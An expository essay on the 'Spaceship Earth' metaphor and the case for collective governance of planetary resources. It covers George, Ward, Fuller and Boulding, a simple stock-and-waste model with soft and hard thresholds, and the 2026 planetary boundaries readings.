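# Governing planetary resources against technological risk: the "Spaceship Earth" argument and its critics

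## The comparison of Earth to a spaceship and the argument drawn from it

"Spaceship Earth" compares the planet to a spacecraft, a closed vessel with limited supplies whose passengers depend on one another to keep it working. Economists, diplomats and environmental writers took up the comparison in the 1960s. Weldon (2020), in *Spaceship Earth metaphor*, finds that advocates of the circular economy, which reuses materials instead of discarding them, still use it. Science in Parliament's *Why Humanity Must Start Treating Earth Like a Shared Spaceship* relays to policymakers the suggestion that the comparison could help them address environmental and economic problems together.

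Most people who compare Earth to a spaceship want to draw a political conclusion. Their argument, called the spaceship framing here, is that Earth is a closed vessel with finite supplies and finite room for waste, so its inhabitants need common rules. Collective governance means common rules on resources or technology that the people affected make jointly, usually through states or treaties.

Anker (2005), in *The Ecological Colonization of Space*, traces the image of Earth as a spaceship to "cabin ecology", the study in the late 1950s of the environment inside a space vehicle. About a hundred engineers and scientists worked on circulating air, water and food in sealed cabins, and the US military paid them because submarines and atomic shelters posed the same problem. The American designer Buckminster Fuller followed this research closely and from about 1963 used it in lectures as a model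 for the whole planet. Anker credits the lectures with inspiring the economist Kenneth Boulding's 1966 essay on the economics of a closed Earth, although Boulding later thought he had probably come up with the image independently. The comparison of Earth to a ship, however, is older than spacecraft.

### George, Ward and Fuller

Henry George described the Earth as voyaging through space at the end of a chapter on population and rent in *Progress and Poverty* (1879). The image is easy to misread without the chapter. George, an American economist and campaigner, was arguing against Thomas Malthus, who held that population presses ever harder on the food supply. George replied that more people usually produce more per head, and that a hundred men working together produce much more than a hundred times what one man can.

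George imagines a settler on an endless prairie of equally good land. Alone, the settler is poor, because he must be his own blacksmith and carpenter and may lose days fetching a vial of medicine. Neighbours arrive, then a store and a school, and in time a city. The plot makes its owner a millionaire, though he may have done nothing to bring this about. George thought minerals followed the same pattern. The Pennsylvania coal and iron fields, worth enormous sums when he wrote, had been valueless fifty years earlier, and he attributed the difference to population.

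"It is a well-provisioned ship, this on which we sail through space," George wrote. When food above decks seems to grow scarce, the crew open a hatch and find supplies they had never dreamed of. But whoever is allowed to say "This is mine!" as the hatch opens gains great command over the labour of everyone else. The ship has no shortage and needs no rationing. Its problem is property, and the remedy George is remembered for, a tax on the value of land, would return to the public a gain that the public had created.

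The British economist Barbara Ward saw the danger in irrational behaviour rather than in a shortage of supplies. Her 1966 book describes humanity as the crew of one small ship on a precarious voyage. *Spaceship Earth. A total institution* (2024), a hostile study by the social scientist Steffen Roth, quotes the central passage at length. Ward imagined somebody in a submarine going mad or getting drunk and running for the controls. Everyone aboard would be in trouble, and so would humanity if one of its members did the same. "Rational behaviour is the condition of survival," she concluded.

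Ward thought the crew was vulnerable because science and technology had tied the world together through communication, transport, trade and "potential nuclear destruction" (quoted in Höhler 2013, *Rebuilding Spaceship Earth*). Her concern had little to do with running out of ore, and her proposals were therefore political. By Weldon's account, she wanted common world institutions and rules to avoid nuclear annihilation, and saw national sovereignty as a tribal system standing in the way. *Space Ship Earth* (Ward 1966) discusses unequal power, ideology and poverty as obstacles to a world community.

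Poverty belongs on that list because Ward thought that gross inequality breeds violence, which is dangerous on a crowded ship. According to the STEPS Centre's *Book: Spaceship Earth by Barbara Ward*, she therefore proposed that rich countries commit a fixed share of their national product to aid, and that new institutions manage aid and trade together. Adlai Stevenson, the US ambassador to the United Nations, had made a similar appeal there in 1965.

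Fuller presented these ideas to American planners in October 1967 and published them in *Operating Manual for Spaceship Earth* (1969). His argument starts from the fact that "no instruction book came with" Spaceship Earth, an omission he thought was deliberate. People had to find out by experiment which red berries would feed them and which would kill them, and a generous reserve of supplies let them stay ignorant for a long time. He believed that they had used up that margin by then. He compared fossil fuels to a car battery, which is there to start the engine, not to drive it. The engine should run on the daily income of energy from sun, wind, tide and water.

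Fuller was as impatient with sovereign states as Ward was. He pictured the Russians at one set of the co-pilot's controls and the Americans at the other, with France in charge of the starboard engines, China in charge of the port engines and the United Nations looking after the passengers. But rather than ask governments to negotiate a solution, he wanted planners, architects and engineers to take the initiative and raise the "performance per pound" of the world's resources until everybody could live well. He expected politicians to give way to computers.

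He also did not warn of scarcity, and he called the population explosion a myth. His views on property sound like George's but rest on convenience. After owning fifty-four cars, he resolved never to own another, and he stressed that this was a practical decision unrelated to George's ideology.

Young, in the encyclopedia entry *Spaceship Earth*, reports an objection that applies mainly to Fuller. Unlike a spaceship, the Earth was not built by people, and picturing it as a machine suggests, rather arrogantly, that humans could control all its operations. Jasanoff, in *Knowing Earth*, observes that few people now believe that more science and better technology will turn humanity into "commanding captains of Spaceship Earth". Ward's version survives this objection better, because a crew can have good reason to keep a drunk away from the controls even if it doesn't understand most of what keeps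 the ship going.

The comparison of Earth to a spaceship can support a land tax, a set of world institutions or a programme of industrial design, and these could easily conflict. Accepting the comparison therefore does not commit someone to any particular proposal.

### The argument in four steps

The argument that later writers defended and attacked combines Ward's politics with Boulding's account of a closed economy. Without the imagery, it runs as follows:

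1. The planet is finite and nearly closed to matter.
2. Separate actors, left to themselves, will overuse it or release harmful technology.
3. Only common rules can prevent this.
4. There is some body that people can trust to make and enforce those rules.

"Nearly closed to matter" in step 1 still leaves the Earth open to energy. Anker quotes the ecologist Eugene Odum, who described making a space cabin by putting a wall around a little piece of the biosphere, so that it is closed to materials but not to energy. The Earth is in much the same position, since sunlight comes in, heat goes out, and very little else crosses the boundary. Boulding made the same exception for energy in *Earth as a Space Ship* (1965), a talk he gave a year before his better-known essay. He thought that with enough energy, people could gather scattered materials back into useful form. So step 1 does not imply that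 everything will soon run out.

The argument depends on the word "only" in step 3. Evidence that separate actors do damage does not show that only common rules would stop them. Higher prices, better technology, private agreements or conscience might also stop them, and the argument fails if any one of these is enough. A more cautious defender could say that common rules work better than the alternatives for certain kinds of damage. That claim is easier to establish, but it no longer supports rules for the planet as a whole.

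There is another gap between steps 3 and 4, because a crew can need a captain without having a good one on board. Someone can accept the claims about limits and overuse, and agree that only common rules would help, but still conclude that any body strong enough to enforce those rules would be more dangerous than the problem.

### Terms for resources and damage

A source supplies materials or energy, and a sink absorbs waste. A country cottage's well is a source, and its septic tank is a sink. Boulding made the same distinction in 1965, saying that people had long been able to treat the Earth as an infinite reservoir for what they took and an infinite cesspool for what they threw away. "In a space ship there are no sewers," he added. Sources and sinks can reach their limits at different times. A society with plenty of coal left may already have emitted as much carbon dioxide as the atmosphere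 can safely hold.

A stock is what exists at a given moment, and throughput is the flow of material from source through use to waste. The coats in a wardrobe are a stock, and the coats that pass through it each year, from shop to rubbish bin, are throughput. Two people can own equally good coats while one throws away ten times as many each year. For a whole economy, Resources' *The Stationary State* describes the flow as running "from mines and wells to dumps and pollution".

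An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on someone other than the person who makes it. A neighbour who lights a bonfire on washing day has little reason to wait, because other people bear the harm when smoke gets into their sheets. The rise in the value of George's prairie farm is a beneficial externality, since the newcomers produced it and the first settler collected it.

A shared resource, which economists call a common-pool resource, is hard to fence off, and one person's use leaves less for others. The hot-water tank in an old block of flats without separate meters is a small example. Each tenant gets the full benefit of a long shower but bears only a fraction of the harm, since the hot water runs out for whoever gets up last. Fisheries and underground water have the same problem on a larger scale.

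Free riding means enjoying a protection that others provide and contributing nothing to it. If the other owners in the block mend the roof, the one who refused to pay stays just as dry. This is why step 3 is about rules rather than good intentions. An owner may sincerely want the roof mended and still not pay, because they hope the others will or are afraid of being the only one who does.

### Two kinds of technological risk

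Step 2 combines two kinds of risk. A cumulative risk is harm that builds up from many small contributions. Carbon emissions are the standard example, since no single car journey measurably changes the climate and the damage comes from billions of them over decades. A single-actor risk is large harm that one state, company or person could cause alone with a powerful technology. Ward's drunk in the submarine is an example. Another is a laboratory releasing an engineered, highly contagious pathogen, which would cause harm however well every other laboratory behaved.

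Climate change and the release of dangerous pathogens need different rules. A climate treaty that covers most emissions removes much of the harm, even if some countries benefit without joining. A ban on releasing pathogens may achieve almost nothing if one laboratory in a hundred ignores it. Regulators can also measure emissions as they happen and lower the limit over time, whereas a rule against a catastrophic release has to work before one occurs.

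The motives also differ. Ordinary self-interest is enough to explain why people burn too much fuel, so a tax or a price can change what they do. It does not explain the drunk, who gains nothing by wrecking the ship, and no price is likely to deter him. Error and malice can each lead to a single disastrous act, and neither responds very well to incentives.

Nuclear weapons present both risks. In 1953 the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the US military, began tracing strontium-90, a radioactive product of fission bombs that settles in soil and then in human bones. Viewpoint Magazine's *The Tragedy of Spaceship Earth* (2020) reports that the monitoring network had forty-four stations in the United States and forty-nine abroad. Each test explosion added a little to the cumulative harm from fallout, while firing the weapons in war would have taken a single decision.

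Unlike the worry about resources, the risk from a single actor does not depend on scarcity. The drunk is dangerous because everyone is on the same ship, however well stocked it is. George's ship, with supplies under every hatch, would be in just as much trouble if a madman reached the controls. Showing that resources are abundant therefore answers only half of the spaceship argument. New inventions may relieve a shortage, but they may also give individuals the means to do greater harm.

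### Who rejects which step

Economists who trust prices and invention mostly criticize step 1. They accept that the planet is finite but argue that this seldom matters in practice, because a scarce material becomes expensive, which pushes people to use less of it, look for more or invent a substitute. George's hatches are an early illustration of this, though he drew a lesson about ownership that many of these economists would resist. Their case is strongest for things that people own and sell. It is weaker for the atmosphere, which nobody owns, because when people can use it as a free sink for waste, no price rises to discourage them.

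Advocates of business-led action reject step 3. They argue that companies can act without waiting for common rules, and will when it is profitable. Viewpoint Magazine, a left-wing publication, lists market-minded entrepreneurs alongside social movements and scientific experts as would-be pilots of the ship. It concedes that entrepreneurs have one advantage, because they need a profitable business rather than a united world. Its main example is Jeff Bezos, whose company Blue Origin plans giant rotating colonies in space, supplied by solar power and by mining beyond the Earth, to reduce pressure on the planet. This plan also challenges step 1, since the ship would no longer be closed. The magazine concludes that none of the three groups has changed the Earth's course.

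Critics of central power object to step 4. Roth compares the imagined ship to what the sociologist Erving Goffman called a total institution, a place such as a prison or barracks where one authority plans all of life, and adds that the ship would have no exit. The biologist Garrett Hardin also attacked step 4, but for nearly the opposite reason. In 1974, he complained that the Earth has no captain and that the United Nations is toothless (Roth 2026, *From Spaceship to Lifeboat*). He thought humanity lived in "a number of sovereign lifeboats", each with limited room, so he opposed much of the aid that Ward had considered necessary for survival.

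## Stocks, waste and thresholds: the physical premise

The spaceship argument starts from the physical claim that the planet is finite and nearly closed to matter. In *Economics of the Coming Spaceship Earth* (1966), Boulding worked out, almost entirely in words, what this would mean for an economy, and in particular how such an economy should judge its own success. Jean-Pierre Gazeau, a physicist at Université Paris Cité, turned part of the idea into equations in *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026). He treats the planet much as engineers treat a space station, accounting for what it holds, what it uses and how fast it can deal with its waste.

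### Open and closed systems

An open system takes things in from outside and puts other things out. The human body is one, since it takes in air, food and water and expels waste. In a closed system every output is an input to some other part, and in Boulding's words "there is no outside at all". He thought closed systems were very rare and that every human society so far had been open. An open society can last indefinitely as long as it has somewhere to get resources and somewhere to dump waste.

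A system can be open to some inputs and closed to others. Boulding looked separately at matter, energy and information, and found the world economy of 1966 open to all three.

As in his 1965 talk, Boulding thought that an economy with enough energy could run without new materials by turning everything it discarded into something it needed. People already recover scattered materials when they fix nitrogen from the air or extract magnesium from the sea.

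Energy is different because the second law of thermodynamics rules out using it repeatedly. Each use degrades it, mostly into heat, so the economy needs a constant supply. Boulding described fossil fuels as a capital stock of stored sunshine, which even optimists expected to last only a few centuries. Fusion might add tens or hundreds of thousands of years. Without it, people would have to go back to living on current income from the sun, which in 1966 they hardly knew how to use. They have since become much better at this. According to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now meet two thirds of the growth in world energy demand.

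Boulding considered information more important than matter or energy. He called capital "frozen knowledge", and pointed out that Japan and Germany rebuilt their bombed factories within about ten years because their people still knew how to run them. Societies can lose knowledge, but most of it comes from people rather than from outside the planet, so it can keep growing on a closed Earth. Economists who expect invention to overcome scarcity could accept this part of his essay as written.

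Describing Earth as closed to matter and open to energy is a good approximation. *The Physics of Sustainability* (Halloy, Chatzimpiros and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about one kilogram of meteorites arrives each second, while people move more than a million kilograms of material. Sunlight delivers energy to the planet at roughly ten thousand times the rate that human machines use it.

Halloy, Chatzimpiros and colleagues are less hopeful than Boulding about gathering scattered materials. In a second paper, *Designing sustainability under Earth-system rate constraints* (2026), they argue that the difficulty is speed. The more dilute a material becomes, the more work it takes to purify, and somebody has to collect and sort it first. If people scatter a metal faster than they can recover it, the usable stock shrinks even though every atom is still on the planet. The 2025 paper puts recycling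 in the European Union at 12 per cent of materials on average, with 24 per cent for metals and 3 per cent for plastics and other materials made from fossil fuels.

Both papers conclude that total throughput has to fall. The recycling figures don't establish this, because low rates partly reflect how cheap new ore and oil are and may rise when prices do. Halloy and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has worked out exactly how much throughput a solar-powered economy could sustain. Still, they fairly correct Boulding by pointing out that a loop people can close in principle may not close fast enough to help.

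### The cowboy economy and the spaceman economy

Boulding called the open economy of the past the "cowboy economy", because the cowboy suggests endless plains and reckless behaviour. The closed economy of the future would be a "spaceman" economy, with no unlimited reservoirs to draw on or pollute.

Boulding's "cowboy" and "spaceman" economies differ most in their attitude to consumption. In the cowboy economy, more production and more consumption are both good, and gross national product, which Boulding regarded as a rough measure of throughput, is a plausible measure of success. In the spaceman economy, throughput should be kept low, and success depends on the stock that people maintain, including the state of their own bodies and minds. If a new technique lets them keep the same stock with less production, they are better off, although national product has gone down.

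Boulding asked whether the good thing is eating or being well fed, and he favoured the second. People eat to restore a condition that wears off, and he thought concerts work the same way. A concert puts someone into the state of "just having gone to a concert", which gradually fades until it is time to go to another. If clothes never wore out and houses never decayed, everybody would be better off, and the economy would need to produce far less.

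Boulding then raised an objection to his own view. He asked whether anyone would want an operation that allowed the body to be fed through a vein during sleep. People enjoy cooking, eating and variety, so some of the value may lie in the activity itself. He left the matter open and complained that economists had ignored it. The objection has limited force, because someone who loves cooking needs a flow of food but gets no pleasure from the packaging or from the fertiliser that washes off the field.

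Boulding also complained that nobody had divided national product into the part from exhaustible resources and the part from renewable ones. Official statisticians have since partly addressed this. The Intersecretariat Working Group on National Accounts (2024), which prepares the international rules for economic statistics, proposed net domestic product as the preferred measure of growth, for use alongside the gross figure. Net domestic product subtracts both wear on buildings and machines and the depletion of natural resources, so a country that pumps out its oil has to count the loss. Governments have agreed to try to introduce the change by 2029 or 2030, according to the news site changemakr.asia.

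Net product is still a flow. National accounts treat a coat as consumed when someone buys it, so ten coats that last a year each add more to net product than one that lasts ten years. Boulding would have ranked the durable coat higher. *Counting What Counts* (2026), by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, comes nearer to what he wanted. It proposes 31 indicators to supplement gross domestic product, and some of them track stocks, which the group sorts into produced, human, social, institutional and natural capital. Separate indicators avoid a problem that Boulding did not solve, which is how to combine a forest and a school in one total, but they provide no overall measure when one stock rises and another falls.

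### Why pollution comes before exhaustion

Boulding expected readers to reply that the spaceman economy was a long way off and that posterity could look after itself. He admitted that it is hard to answer someone who asks what posterity has ever done for him. His best reply was that people live better when they identify with a community that stretches into the past and the future, and that a society that stops doing so soon falls apart.

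Even people who care about posterity usually discount it, giving future harm less weight the further away it is. At 5 per cent a year, the weight halves about every fourteen years. Boulding wrote that a dollar a century away would count for about one and a half cents, but the correct figure is about three quarters of a cent, which makes his point stronger. He also considered adding another 5 per cent for uncertainty, which would shrink the dollar to three quarters of a cent in only fifty years, when today's grandchildren may still be at work.

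Boulding thought a moral person might well refuse to discount the future at all. But he accepted that most people do discount it, and used this to explain why conservation usually has to be justified by some more urgent concern.

Pollution gave Boulding a reason to act that did not depend on the distant future. "Los Angeles has run out of air," he wrote, Lake Erie had become a cesspool, and the oceans were filling with lead and the insecticide DDT. He thought the atmosphere might become the major problem within a generation. He conceded that the cities of earlier centuries had probably been filthier, but people were now fouling the whole planet rather than just their own neighbourhoods.

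Boulding's account of the economy suggests why waste sinks would fail before ores and fuels ran out. People buy and sell ores and fuels, but the atmosphere and the oceans, as he put it, do not enter into the exchange system, so people pay nothing to fill them with waste.

Boulding accepted the ordinary remedy that follows from this diagnosis. He wrote that many immediate pollution problems arise because prices fail, and that corrective taxes could solve many of them. If polluters had to pay for the losses they caused, they would spend more on preventing them. Lawsuits could not do the same job, because pollution typically harms many people slightly and none of them loses enough to sue. He expected a law that taxed social damage to prevent "a very large proportion of current pollution". Such a law would raise awkward questions of fairness about old nuisances, whose owners had in a sense bought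 the right to continue, but he thought a few rather arbitrary decisions would deal with those.

That is a considerable concession, because a town with smog may need only a tax and an inspector. Common rules are still needed, since a tax is itself a rule for everyone who pollutes, and no government can tax chimneys in another country. But these rules require much less than a world authority. Boulding said his essay dealt with larger and harder problems, and he hoped societies would learn to approach them by solving the smaller ones first.

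### Three stocks and their equations

Boulding gave no way to tell how close an economy is to trouble. Gazeau tries to supply one, using the vocabulary of life-support engineering. The crew of the International Space Station live by explicit budgets for oxygen, water and food. They can throw waste overboard, but waste on Earth has to stay somewhere on the planet.

His model follows three quantities. R is a stock of resources that can regenerate, W is a stock of harmful waste, and N is activity, which may stand for population, economic output or anything else that uses materials. The expression dR/dt means the rate at which R changes over time.

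- Resources: dR/dt = ρ(R) − aN + χε(W)
- Waste: dW/dt = bN − ε(W)
- Activity: dN/dt = N × g(R, W)

In the first equation, natural regrowth, ρ(R), adds to the resource stock, and each unit of activity removes an amount a. A fraction χ of the waste becomes a usable resource again after processing. In the second equation, each unit of activity adds an amount b of waste, and processing, ε(W), removes waste. Processing covers everything that makes waste harmless or puts it out of reach, from sewage works to soil bacteria. In the third equation, activity grows or shrinks at a rate g that depends on the other two stocks.

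For regrowth, Gazeau uses ρ(R) = sR(1 − R/Rmax), where s is the growth rate of a small stock and Rmax is the largest stock the environment can hold. A fish population behaves roughly like this. Suppose a lake has room for 1,000 tonnes of fish and a sparse population grows by 20 per cent a year. Regrowth is then fastest when the lake holds 500 tonnes, at 50 tonnes a year, and no method of fishing can take more than that indefinitely. In the full model, the same limit means that the resource stock falls whenever activity exceeds sRmax / [4(a − χb)], whatever happens to the waste.

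He models waste processing as ε(W) = εmax × W/(K + W). Processing speeds up as waste accumulates but never quite reaches its maximum rate, εmax, and this limit produces most of the interesting results. K is the amount of waste at which processing runs at half its maximum rate.

### Soft and hard thresholds

To study waste on its own, Gazeau temporarily leaves out resources and lets activity grow at the rate g(W) = r(1 − W/Wc). Here W is the level of waste, r is the growth rate in a clean environment, and Wc is the danger level, at which waste does enough harm to stop growth. Above Wc, activity contracts.

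His worked example sets the processing capacity at 10, K at 5, the danger level at 8 and waste per unit of activity at 1. The units are arbitrary. If someone holds activity constant, waste rises or falls until production matches processing, as long as a match is possible:

| Activity | Level at which waste settles | What waste at that level does to activity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.14 | lets it grow |
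| 6 | 7.5 | lets it grow very slowly |
| 6.15 | 8 | stops growth: the soft threshold |
| 8 | 20 | makes it shrink |
| 9 | 45 | makes it shrink |
| 10 | never settles | the hard threshold |

Waste piles up without end once activity reaches the hard threshold, εmax/b. This happens, for example, if activity produces 10 units of waste and the system can never process quite 10.

The soft threshold is lower because processing is still well below its maximum when waste reaches the danger level of 8 units. At that level, the system processes 10 × 8/13, or 6.15 units. Production above that will push waste past the danger level, even though more than a third of the nominal capacity is unused. An inspector who compared waste production of 8 with a capacity of 10 would report a comfortable margin, while waste was already heading for two and a half times the danger level.

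The outcome depends on whether activity responds to the harm. Gazeau proves that if it responds immediately, it ends up at the soft threshold from any starting point. With r at 0.3, it swings above and below 6.15 about every 14 time units, and each swing is smaller than the last. Activity can pass the hard threshold during an early swing, but it then falls back below it. It stays above only if growth responds to the waste late or not at all, or is driven by something else.

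Activity stops growing at 6.15 because waste is doing too much damage for further growth, and the damage continues for as long as activity stays at that level. In a real society, the damage might be illness or failed harvests. The result also depends on an immediate response to the damage, a condition that is hard to meet. When smoke drifts across a border or carbon dioxide warms the climate decades later, the people who decide how much to emit do not feel the harm when they decide, so their activity may keep growing long after it has passed the soft threshold.

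### Reserve time

Reserve time is how long a resource stock or waste sink will take to reach a critical level, under a stated assumption about use. For a resource, it is roughly the amount above the critical level divided by the rate of net loss. For waste, it is the remaining capacity below the danger level divided by the rate of accumulation.

The simplest estimate for waste assumes that processing always runs at full capacity. In the same example, with 2 units of waste at the start and activity held at 12, there is room for 6 more units before the danger level. Waste production exceeds capacity by 2 units per time unit, so the danger level should be at most 3 time units away. Waste actually reaches it in 0.85 time units. With only 2 units of waste to work on, the system at first processes 2.86 units per time unit rather than 10, so waste accumulates at more than 9 units per time unit.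 Processing speeds up as waste builds, but has reached only 6.15 when waste hits the danger level. On average, waste accumulates at about 7 units per time unit, over three times as fast as the simple estimate assumed.

When activity is below the hard threshold, the simple method gives no warning. At an activity of 8, for example, production is less than capacity, so the method predicts that waste will never reach the danger level. Solving the equation properly shows that waste reaches that level in about 2.07 time units.

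Gazeau's general principle is that the binding constraint is whichever buffer becomes critical first. In the human body, waste buildup from complete kidney failure can kill within days or weeks if untreated, while a person can go without food for weeks. But lack of oxygen, which is also a resource, kills much faster than either. The model therefore doesn't show that pollution must come before exhaustion. Boulding's claim was an observation about the twentieth century, and each material has to be checked separately.

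He was right about carbon, for which measurements exist. The Global Carbon Project estimates that the world can emit another 150 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide before warming reaches 1.5°C. At the 2026 rate of total emissions, about 43.3 billion tonnes a year, that allowance would last around three and a half years. Trends MENA's *Fossil fuel reserves contain 3.5tn tonnes of CO2* reports a database estimate of the carbon dioxide that burning all remaining reserves would release. At the current rate of fossil emissions, 38.2 billion tonnes a year, those reserves would last about ninety years.

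The first figure depends heavily on the choice of threshold. Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026) lists budgets of 525 billion tonnes for an even chance of staying within 1.7°C and 1,055 billion for 2°C. At current emissions, these would last about 12 and 24 years. The choice of danger level depends on how much harm people are willing to accept, so it cannot be settled by physics. But at any of the three thresholds, the carbon budget would run out long before the fuel.

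The capacity of a natural sink also changes from year to year. Plants and soils absorb a large part of the CO2 that people emit, but the El Niño weather pattern of 2023–24 severely weakened that uptake. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports that uptake recovered to a record high in 2025 and projects that the current El Niño will weaken it again in 2027. A reserve time calculated from a year of strong uptake may therefore be too long.

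### What recycling gains

Recycling reduces the waste that needs processing. If people recover 40 per cent of waste before it reaches the harmful stock, each unit of activity leaves 0.6 units instead of 1, so both thresholds rise by a factor of 1/0.6, or five thirds. In Gazeau's example, the soft threshold rises from 6.15 to 10.26 and the hard threshold from 10 to 16.67. Activity of 10, which would previously have made waste grow without limit, is now just below the soft threshold.

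But the improvement happens once, and activity keeps growing. At 3 per cent a year, activity grows by a factor of five thirds in about 17 years, which brings it back to where it stood in relation to both thresholds. Recycling 90 per cent would raise the thresholds tenfold, and growth would offset that in about 78 years. Growth would offset the gain from recycling 12 per cent, the European average for all materials, in a little over four years. To keep total waste level while activity grows by 3 per cent a year, people would have to cut waste per unit of activity by about 2.9 per cent every year, indefinitely.

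This arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that growth always means using more material. An economy that grows by selling better software or longer-lasting coats may add little to N in Gazeau's sense. A fixed recycling rate cannot keep up with exponential growth in material use, but it does not follow that incomes have to stop rising.

High recovery rates are possible in practice for some materials. Gazeau's example is the dark earth of central Amazonia, where people worked charcoal, bone and refuse into poor soils for centuries before Columbus. The soils have stayed fertile long after the farmers left. Synthetic chemicals are much harder to deal with. A few billionths of a gram per litre of the oestrogen used in contraceptive pills nearly wiped out the minnows in an experimental lake, so this waste is dangerous even at extremely low concentrations. Antibiotic residues can reduce the capacity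 to deal with waste by killing the microbes that would otherwise break it down.

### From the model to the planet

Gazeau does not offer the model as a forecast, since he chose the example's numbers for teaching and the curves' shapes for convenience, and fitted neither to data about the Earth. The model uses one R and one W to represent thousands of materials whose reserve times may differ enormously. Earth scientists who estimate planetary boundaries are trying to measure what he assumes. He says the soft and hard thresholds are simpler versions of results that economists of pollution had already obtained. His contribution is mainly the engineering vocabulary and the equal treatment of resources and waste.

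The model's most important omission is how people adapt to scarcity and waste. A society that runs short of one resource cannot switch to another, as an electricity company short of copper might switch to aluminium. The equations also don't let people invent a cleaner process in response to waste. Someone can enter a higher processing capacity or a lower value for b by hand, but activity itself can respond to waste only by shrinking. The model therefore leaves out the effects of prices and invention, which some people believe usually deal with scarcity. Economists raised similar objections to the much more detailed simulation behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972).

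Gazeau accounts for the materials and upkeep that treatment plants need, so in his model improving waste-processing capacity lowers the resource ceiling. He also notes that a war or a volcanic eruption could reduce processing capacity all at once, which his smooth equations cannot represent. The thresholds therefore cover cumulative risk but not single-actor risk.

The three equations also omit energy, although it arrives from outside in enormous quantities. As Boulding saw, energy allows people to gather scattered materials. With enough of it and the right equipment, they could raise the processing capacity far above its natural level, even for carbon dioxide. Earth's being closed to matter therefore does not by itself set a particular ceiling on activity, which depends on what people can build and how quickly. So far they have built very little for this purpose. The Global Carbon Project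 calculates that new methods of removing carbon dioxide from the air, excluding forest planting, offset less than thirty minutes of fossil emissions per year.

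## Measuring the limits: planetary boundaries

Gazeau's model uses danger levels he invented for teaching. In 2009, 28 scientists led by Johan Rockström, who ran the Stockholm Resilience Centre in Sweden, tried to estimate real ones for the whole planet. They proposed nine planetary boundaries, each a scientific estimate of how far people can disturb one of the Earth's large natural processes, such as the climate or the water cycle, before risk rises markedly. Scientists have revised the boundaries several times since.

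### How scientists draw the lines

The reference point is the Holocene, the fairly stable period of about 11,700 years since the last ice age, when people took up farming and built cities. In *Addressing some key misconceptions*, Rockström (2012) argued that the Holocene is the only state of the planet known to be able to support the modern world. His group therefore looked for the processes that keep the Earth in that state and tried to work out how far each could safely change.

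For each process, scientists choose one or more control variables, measurable quantities that represent the condition of the whole process. They set two levels for each variable, the boundary and the high-risk line. The safe zone ends at the boundary. Risk increases from there to the high-risk line, beyond which they expect severe and perhaps irreversible damage.

The lines are far apart mainly because nobody knows exactly where serious trouble starts. Rockström's group estimated a range and put the boundary at its cautious end. By contrast, Gazeau's soft and hard thresholds would both exist even if people understood the system perfectly.

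The boundary for carbon dioxide in the air is 350 parts per million, and the high-risk line is 450. Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries breached as oceans cross dangerous threshold* gives the 2025 reading as 423, which is 73 per cent of the way from the boundary to the high-risk line. The 2026 reading is 426, or 76 per cent. If the concentration keeps rising by three parts per million a year, it will reach the high-risk line in eight years.

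The figure of 76 per cent is a position on a scale, not the probability of a disaster. Katherine Richardson, an Earth scientist at the University of Copenhagen, compares such readings to high blood pressure, which makes a heart attack more likely but not certain (Thompson 2026, *9 ‘boundaries’ keep Earth livable. We’ve breached 7 of them*).

The climate has a second control variable, radiative forcing, which is the extra heat that people's emissions trap, in watts per square metre. Globaïa's *A Living Field Guide* (2026) gives a boundary of 1, a high-risk line of 1.5 and a reading of 3.1. Radiative forcing is far beyond its high-risk line, although carbon dioxide has not reached its own.

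Other gases, such as methane, explain part of the difference, but the forcing lines are also much stricter than the concentration lines. By a standard approximation, the forcing from carbon dioxide is 5.35 × ln(C/280) watts per square metre, where C is its concentration in parts per million and 280 is its pre-industrial level. Carbon dioxide alone would then reach 1.5 watts per square metre at about 370 parts per million, well below 450. The zone a process falls in can therefore depend on the choice of control variable.

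### The 2026 readings

The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) in Germany publishes an annual assessment of all nine processes. More than 60 scientists wrote this year's edition, which compares 14 control variables with their boundary values. PIK's *Planetary Health Check* (2026) concludes that people have crossed seven of the nine boundaries. The readings in the table come from Globaïa's *A Living Planet* (2026), a companion to the assessment.

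| Process | 2026 reading | Zone |
|---|---|---|
| Climate | Carbon dioxide at 426 parts per million; forcing of 3.1 watts per square metre | High risk |
| Living things ("biosphere integrity") | 100 extinctions per million species a year; people use up or prevent 21% of plant growth | High risk |
| Nutrients | People add 165 million tonnes of nitrogen and 18.2 million tonnes of phosphorus a year | High risk |
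| Synthetic substances ("novel entities") | No single figure | High risk |
| Land use | 64% of forest remains | Increasing risk |
| Fresh water | Disturbed river flow on 22.6% of land and disturbed soil moisture on 22% | Increasing risk |
| Ocean acidification | Saturation of 2.85 for aragonite, a mineral in shells | Increasing risk |
| Aerosols (airborne particles) | Difference of 0.06 between the hemispheres | Safe |
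| Ozone layer | 286 Dobson units, a measure of thickness | Safe |

According to Thompson, all seven crossed boundaries are at their worst readings since 2009. The headline figure of "seven of nine" counts them equally, although the extinction rate is ten times its boundary of 10 extinctions per million species a year and ocean acidity has only just passed its boundary.

The number of crossed boundaries has grown partly because scientists have defined more of them. *Ecology, ethology, and evolution in the Anthropocene* counts three in 2009, four by 2015 and later six, and ocean acidification became the seventh in 2025. Scientists took more than a decade to define the boundary for synthetic substances, so its addition to the count doesn't show that people crossed it recently. Worsening measurements of individual processes are better evidence of decline.

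Ozone and aerosols are the only processes that improved over the past decade, according to We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (2026). The ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light, is thicker than its boundary of 277 Dobson units and has been healing since governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying it. However, Sangomla's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (2026) notes that the recovery has slowed. The layer is still thinner than it was in the mid-twentieth century, and rocket launches and falling space debris may put new pressure on it.

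The planetary boundaries framework tracks aerosols by the difference in haze between the northern and southern hemispheres, because an imbalance can shift where rain falls. The difference has narrowed as pollution has declined, but in principle it would also narrow if the south became dirtier, so it is a poor guide to how clean the air is.

### Novel entities

Technological risk enters the framework most directly through novel entities, which are synthetic chemicals, plastics and other substances that people create or release in quantities not previously found in nature. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Novel entities* also includes heavy metals, radioactive materials and genetically modified organisms. The category is hard to measure because harm can go unnoticed for a long time. Manufacturers put the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer in fridges and spray cans for decades before anyone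 discovered their effect.

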